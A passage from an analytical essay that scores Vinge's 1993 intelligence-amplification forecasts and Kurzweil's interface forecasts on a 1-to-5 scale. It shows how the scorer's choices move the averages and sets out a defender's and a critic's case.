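| Decision support that the user guides | Assistants accept instructions and corrections, but many people use them as oracles | 2 |
| Software that makes a team better than its members | Shared documents and databases are routine | 2 |
| The Internet as a joint human and machine tool | Search engines, Wikipedia | 1 |

The score of 2 for team software is generous. Vinge wanted someone to invent a sort of "Rules of Order" for groups working through computers, which would hold members' attention better than a meeting does and separate what they know from their egos. Few people who spend their days in video calls would say this has happened.

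Including the projects improves the generous average only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.6, because it was already good. It improves the strict average from 3.2 to 2.2 and raises the share of items rated true or weakly true from one in six to eight in thirteen (62 per cent). Vinge would then appear to have done well on a strict reading, although the ratings of his central claims would not change.

### Which judgment moves the total most

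Each row of this table starts from the strict average of 3.2 and changes one decision:

| Decision | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the three open claims false | 4.2 | +1.0 |
| Add the seven projects | 2.2 | −0.9 |
| Take "may become" literally | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| Credit the assistant's answers to its user | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| Leave out the Ph.D. remark | 3.0 | −0.2 |

The score depends most on how the open claims are treated. A scorer who marks them false in December 2026 is four years early, but if nothing changes, any strict scorer will have to do so on 1 January 2031. Of the decisions a scorer can defend today, counting the projects affects the score most, though that decision is about which items belong on the list rather than whether anything Vinge forecast has happened.

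Counting the machine's ability as the user's, a move philosophers disagree about, raises the average by only a third of a point. It changes the ratings of the endpoint and the date from open to weakly true, and the other four stay the same. The effect is small partly because the average gives the endpoint no more weight than a passing remark about intelligence tests. A reader who cares only about the endpoint would consider this choice decisive.

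Vinge's forecast can score almost anywhere on the scale, depending on these decisions. The most generous combination, which applies generous criteria, reads "may" literally and includes the projects, gives 1.5. The strictest, which treats the window as already closed, gives 4.2.

### Kurzweil's interface forecasts on the same scale

Kurzweil forecast a fully convincing, full-body sense of touch for 2019, and every one of Armstrong's volunteers who rated that forecast gave it a 5. They disagreed most about his claim that a student would rarely suffer from not having a computer, for which the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7. On a scale from 1 to 5, a standard deviation that large is possible only if the average is between about 1.9 and 4.1. The volunteers' average for all 105 statements was about 3.8.

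Kurzweil's forecasts about worn and invisible computers can be scored in the same way as Vinge's. He predicted that by 2009 people would have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, the economist Arnold Kling thought this seemed wrong, but noted that smartphones had taken over the functions Kurzweil expected those computers to perform, some of them after 2009. A generous scorer can therefore give the forecast a 2, while a strict scorer who counts the computers gives it a 5.

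| Kurzweil's forecast | Generous | Strict | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen computers on and around the body (2009) | 2 | 5 | One phone does the work of several |
| Computers mostly invisible (2019) | 1 | 5 | Hidden chips run cars and appliances, but people spent 2019 looking at screens |
| 3D displays in glasses or contact lenses routine (2019) | 4 | 5 | Headsets were on sale, but few people used one daily |
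| People deal with machines mainly by speech and gesture (2019) | 2 | 5 | Swiping a screen is a gesture of sorts |
| **Average** | **2.3** | **5.0** | |

Kurzweil scores a little worse than Vinge on the generous reading and much worse on the strict one. This does not show that Vinge was the better forecaster of interfaces. His strict score benefits from three claims that are still open because he chose a distant date and gave few details. Kurzweil specified what people would be wearing and when, so a strict scorer could check his claims.

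Numerical forecasts leave even less room for generous readings. Kurzweil forecast that life expectancy would pass one hundred by 2019, and *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with the actual American figure of 78.9 years. Even a generous reading could not score that forecast above a 5. Vinge's scorers would have much less to disagree about if he had forecast how many seconds a request to a computer would take in 2030.

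### The case that the trend was the substance

A defender of Vinge would say that these ratings give too much weight to one dramatic sentence. The practical message of the 1993 essay was that research on networks and interfaces was "as profound (and potentially wild) as artificial intelligence", and that people should treat it that way. Vinge also wrote that people "vastly underestimated" the power and influence of the Internet. This claim could have been wrong, and it was about a network that most people had never used. It was very good advice by Armstrong's test of whether a believer could have profited, because someone who acted on it in 1993 would have invested in the web and mobile computing years before most investors did.

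The defender can add that Vinge expected a run-up to the transition and said in 2011 that people could track it. He also described what close coupling might look like, using an idea from the science-fiction writer David Brin. The computer would be a "neo-neocortex" that supplied as much processing power as needed, and the human part would supply what people have always been good at, wanting things and setting goals. A person telling an AI assistant what to do in 2026 fits that description rather well. On this view, the six ratings penalize Vinge for the end of his forecast even though he got the first three-quarters right.

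The remark about the Internet deserves more credit than anything in the table and would score 1 on both the generous and strict readings. But it supports Vinge's network route, which he always listed separately from interfaces. Brin's picture is less helpful than it looks. If the human part only has to want things, then anyone with a wish and a good enough machine is superhuman, as in the case of the lawyer who copies out the program's list.

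### The case that nothing distinctive came true

A critic would reply that the trend was not Vinge's idea, since Licklider and Engelbart had forecast it thirty years earlier, and that it was a safe forecast by 1993. If a well-informed person that year gave a 99 per cent chance that computers would go on helping people with intellectual work, a correct forecast of this conveys about 0.014 bits of information. If the same person gave superhuman users a 5 per cent chance, a correct forecast of them would convey 4.3 bits, as much as about 300 independent correct forecasts as safe as the trend. These probabilities are guesses, but better guesses would still leave a large gap.

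Vinge's own essay also supports the critic. It mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" decades earlier, in a conversation about the "accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Vinge commented that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. If better tools were enough, Vinge would have had no reason to distinguish his version from von Neumann's.

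Phones and search engines are also poor evidence because they fit the golden age of powerful hardware that Vinge expected if the Singularity did *not* happen. AI assistants fit that golden age much less well, since he expected progress to end during it. But they don't support his interface forecast much, because they are surprising for what the machine can do rather than for their interface.

The critic is wrong on one point, because Vinge did make a distinctive claim about amplification that people can judge without waiting for superhuman users. He said it would be much easier than AI, and few AI researchers in 1993 would have agreed. Of his claims about interfaces, this one has done worst so far, with a 3 from the generous scorer and a 4 from the strict one.
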